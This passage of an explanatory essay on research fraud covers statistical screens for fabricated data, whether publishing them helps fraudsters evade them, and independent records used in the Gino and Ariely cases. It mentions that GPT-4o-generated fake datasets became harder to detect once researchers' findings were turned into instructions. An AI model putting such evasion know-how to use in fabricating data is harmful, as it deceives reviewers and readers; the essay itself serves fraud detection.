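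Most of the retracted papers in the sample came from social and personality psychology between 2005 and 2015, which Crone attributes partly to Diederik Stapel's many retractions. If a few prolific fabricators wrote much of the sample, the results largely describe their habits, and the 70 papers provide less information than 70 independent cases would. If large effects helped to get these authors caught, the comparison also overstates how well effect size would detect other fabrications.

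Some controls may contain fabrications that nobody has noticed. Crone also extracted the means and standard deviations with no second person to check them. At least one printed result must be wrong, because its 95% confidence interval (0.38 to 0.48) excludes its estimate (0.71).

Large effects are still a good reason to look more closely. *Implausible Effects of Psychological Interventions*, a preprint from November 2025, develops a simple tool for flagging them in trials of psychological treatments. It notes that such results are unlikely to reflect real treatment effects, but that reviewers can rarely verify this and so often keep the trials in their analyses.

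Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts depression treatment study* (2026) describes a case in which a flag led to an inspection. In October 2024, Williams, a teacher of research methods, raised concerns on the discussion site PubPeer and with the journal about the size of the effects in a depression study. Reviewers then found significant statistical anomalies and recommended an independent reanalysis of the data, and the journal retracted the paper.

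### Whether to publish the methods

Fabricators can learn what to avoid from a published screen. Mo and colleagues expect detection and evasion to develop together, making any single kind of check less effective over time. GPT-4o's eye datasets show how fast this can happen: signs of fabrication fell from 34% of tests to 5% after the researchers turned their findings into instructions. If publication halved the sensitivity of the variance analysis, to 11.5%, a flag would raise the probability of fabrication from 2% to 19%, instead of to 32%. A pass, which already changes the probability very little, would lower it only to 1.8%.

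But each published check also gives a fabricator more work. Someone who knows that screeners compare correlations still has to find out what the real correlations are. Simonsohn thinks fraud would inevitably decline if journals, funders or universities promoted or required the posting of raw data. In his two cases, Smeesters and Sanna, he used their raw data to rule out innocent explanations, including one that a suspect had offered. These cases show that raw data can help establish fraud, but they don't show how many people a posting policy would deter.

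Openness about how a check was done also protects the accused. In the dispute over whether men can smell sexual arousal, the original researchers could answer the charge of impossible means because they could see which denominator their critic had used. Stating results conditionally helps too, because an accused author then knows which assumption to contest. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends saying, for instance, that a mean is inconsistent if the scores were whole numbers and the sample size is correct.

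A secret screen offers no such chance, and outsiders cannot measure its false positive rate. Mo and colleagues warn that a false positive can delay sound evidence, waste reviewers' time and damage reputations, and they want screening systems to document their error rates.

Hartgerink and colleagues conclude that many people could use published methods to detect fabrication, while only a few would use them to evade detection. They still advise against relying on statistics alone to detect fabrication. Journals could use the better screens during peer review, and investigators could use them in formal inquiries, where fabrication is presumably more common. Hartgerink and colleagues suggest that effects above about r = .95 could prompt an initial check.

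After a flag, they want a researcher who does not know the earlier result to inspect the data, because a suspicious first test can bias the rest of the investigation. They also ask for a rigorous protocol with due process. They argue that a fabricated dataset need not fail every test, since it may resemble genuine data in some respects. By the same reasoning, passing a test does not rule out fabrication.

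In the longer run, they would rather see effort go into the causes of fabrication, such as careers that depend on how many papers a person publishes. They also recommend more "penetration testing", in which researchers find out how dishonest people could fool the system, as security firms attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses.

### Records that other people hold

Simulating a data file does not create matching records in the archives of a hospital, a survey company or another laboratory. Such records can be much stronger evidence than the result of a screen if the fabricator could not have changed them.

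A trial registration that reached the registry before the first patient enrolled shows that someone had announced a plan by then. It may also state the intended sample size and outcomes, which a reader can compare with the paper. It does not show that the trial took place. In the post *Scientists can't even prove their data are real*, the psychologist Alex Holcombe argues that preregistration in psychology likewise gives evidence of when researchers formed their hypothesis but no evidence that their data are real.

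Discrepancies between a registration and a paper are also too common to be strong evidence of fabrication. According to Mo and colleagues, a project that checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals found an average of 5.4 silently added outcomes per trial. A missing registration can still be a reason to leave a trial out of a review. A Cochrane review of ivermectin for COVID-19 checked trials for retraction, prospective registration, ethics approval, a plausible team of authors, adequate reporting and plausible results. It excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, but that figure does not measure how many were fabricated.

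Hospital records can confirm that a patient existed, attended on a given day and received a treatment. They can fail to expose fabrication if the fabricator used real patients, as the Dutch neurologist in the stroke trial did with patients from his own clinic. An investigator would then need evidence that the patient took part, such as a signed consent form, a blood sample or the patient's own account. Privacy rules may prevent outsiders from seeing any of this.

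An instrument's log can show that a machine ran at a certain time, but not that the right sample was in it. This is true even when the researcher has no control over the records. Holcombe believes that some makers of biological instruments already have their machines send records automatically to a database that the manufacturer manages.

Survey companies hold similar records. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, compares the dataset that Francesca Gino posted for a 2020 paper with two colleagues against the version in her account at the survey company Qualtrics. In the study, 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day, then rated how morally impure a networking event made them feel. The ratings of 104 participants differed between the two versions, and the paper's reported effect appeared only in the posted one.

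Data Colada had inferred much of this from the posted file alone. In the group that wrote about duties, too few people had answered 1 to every question and too many had answered 2 or 3 throughout, which suggested that someone had raised the ratings. The Qualtrics records showed that change for 76 people. The Harvard Crimson reports that Harvard's retraction notices for Gino's papers relied on discrepancies between the posted data and originals from Qualtrics or research assistants.

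Gino replied that someone with access to her account might have altered the Qualtrics copy. Qualtrics stored the data, but anyone with her password could edit them, so the record was less independent than it looks. Participants' written comments provided a further check. One person wrote that the event felt "dirty", and their dirtiness rating was 7 in the Qualtrics data but 1 in the posted data. If the posted version were the true one, an intruder would have had to change ratings that contradicted the comments into ratings that matched them.

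Files that an accused person supplies deserve more caution. In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found a file supporting the published results of another experiment, from the 2012 honesty paper. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes the analysis by Harvard's forensic expert. The file was on a 2024 copy of her work laptop, but a 2021 copy had a different file with the same name in the same folder. The spreadsheet's internal record dated its last change to September 2023, while the computer's file catalogue dated it to July 2010. Normal saving and copying cannot make the internal date later than the catalogue date.

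The laptop's log also recorded that the file was transferred from a USB drive in September 2023. Harvard alleges that Gino fabricated the file. She denies this and says it is genuine and came from materials stored in her former office. Her lawsuit against Harvard was still pending in July 2026.

Independent replication tests the finding rather than the original data. If other researchers repeat a study and don't find the effect, the original result becomes less credible, but honest results also fail to replicate because of chance, different participants or changes in procedure. If 90% of fabricated findings and 50% of honest ones failed to replicate, a failed replication would raise the probability of fabrication from 2% to only 3.5%. A successful replication can't prove that the original data were real either, since a fabricator may have guessed a true effect.

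In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people proofread far better with evenly spaced deadlines than with a single final one. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2026) found that deadlines made a negligible difference. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), the journal's editor did not think the failed replication alone was reason to consider a retraction or an investigation.

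But Hyndman had also kept data files that came from Ariely's email account in 2006, and the replication supplied genuine data to compare them with. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Data Colada, 2026) reports the results.

| Feature | Original data | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between scores on the three proofreading tasks | .03 to .27 | .74 to .90 |
| Correlations between the minutes reported for each task | .05 to .17 | .79 to .95 |
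| Reported times that were round numbers | 12% | 85% |

Eighteen of the 20 people with a single final deadline had the same scores on all three tasks as someone else in the file. The effect was d = 2.5, larger than the height difference between men and women (about 1.8). This corresponds to a correlation of .79, so the threshold of .95 suggested by Hartgerink and colleagues would have missed it.

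Ariely had earlier objected that the files might not contain the actual data, but Data Colada could reproduce the published means and standard errors from them. The evidence on the paper's other main experiment included an early draft and the original peer reviews from 2001, which Wertenbroch had kept. Data Colada concluded that someone had falsified an analysis to satisfy the reviewers. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did on 2 September 2026.

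These records survived because other people happened to keep them. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) wrote that he could not answer the questions about the experiments from the documents he still had. BuzzFeed News reports that he also lacked the original data when researchers questioned a 2004 study of his. An honest researcher may have lost files of that age too, so their absence is weak evidence of fabrication.
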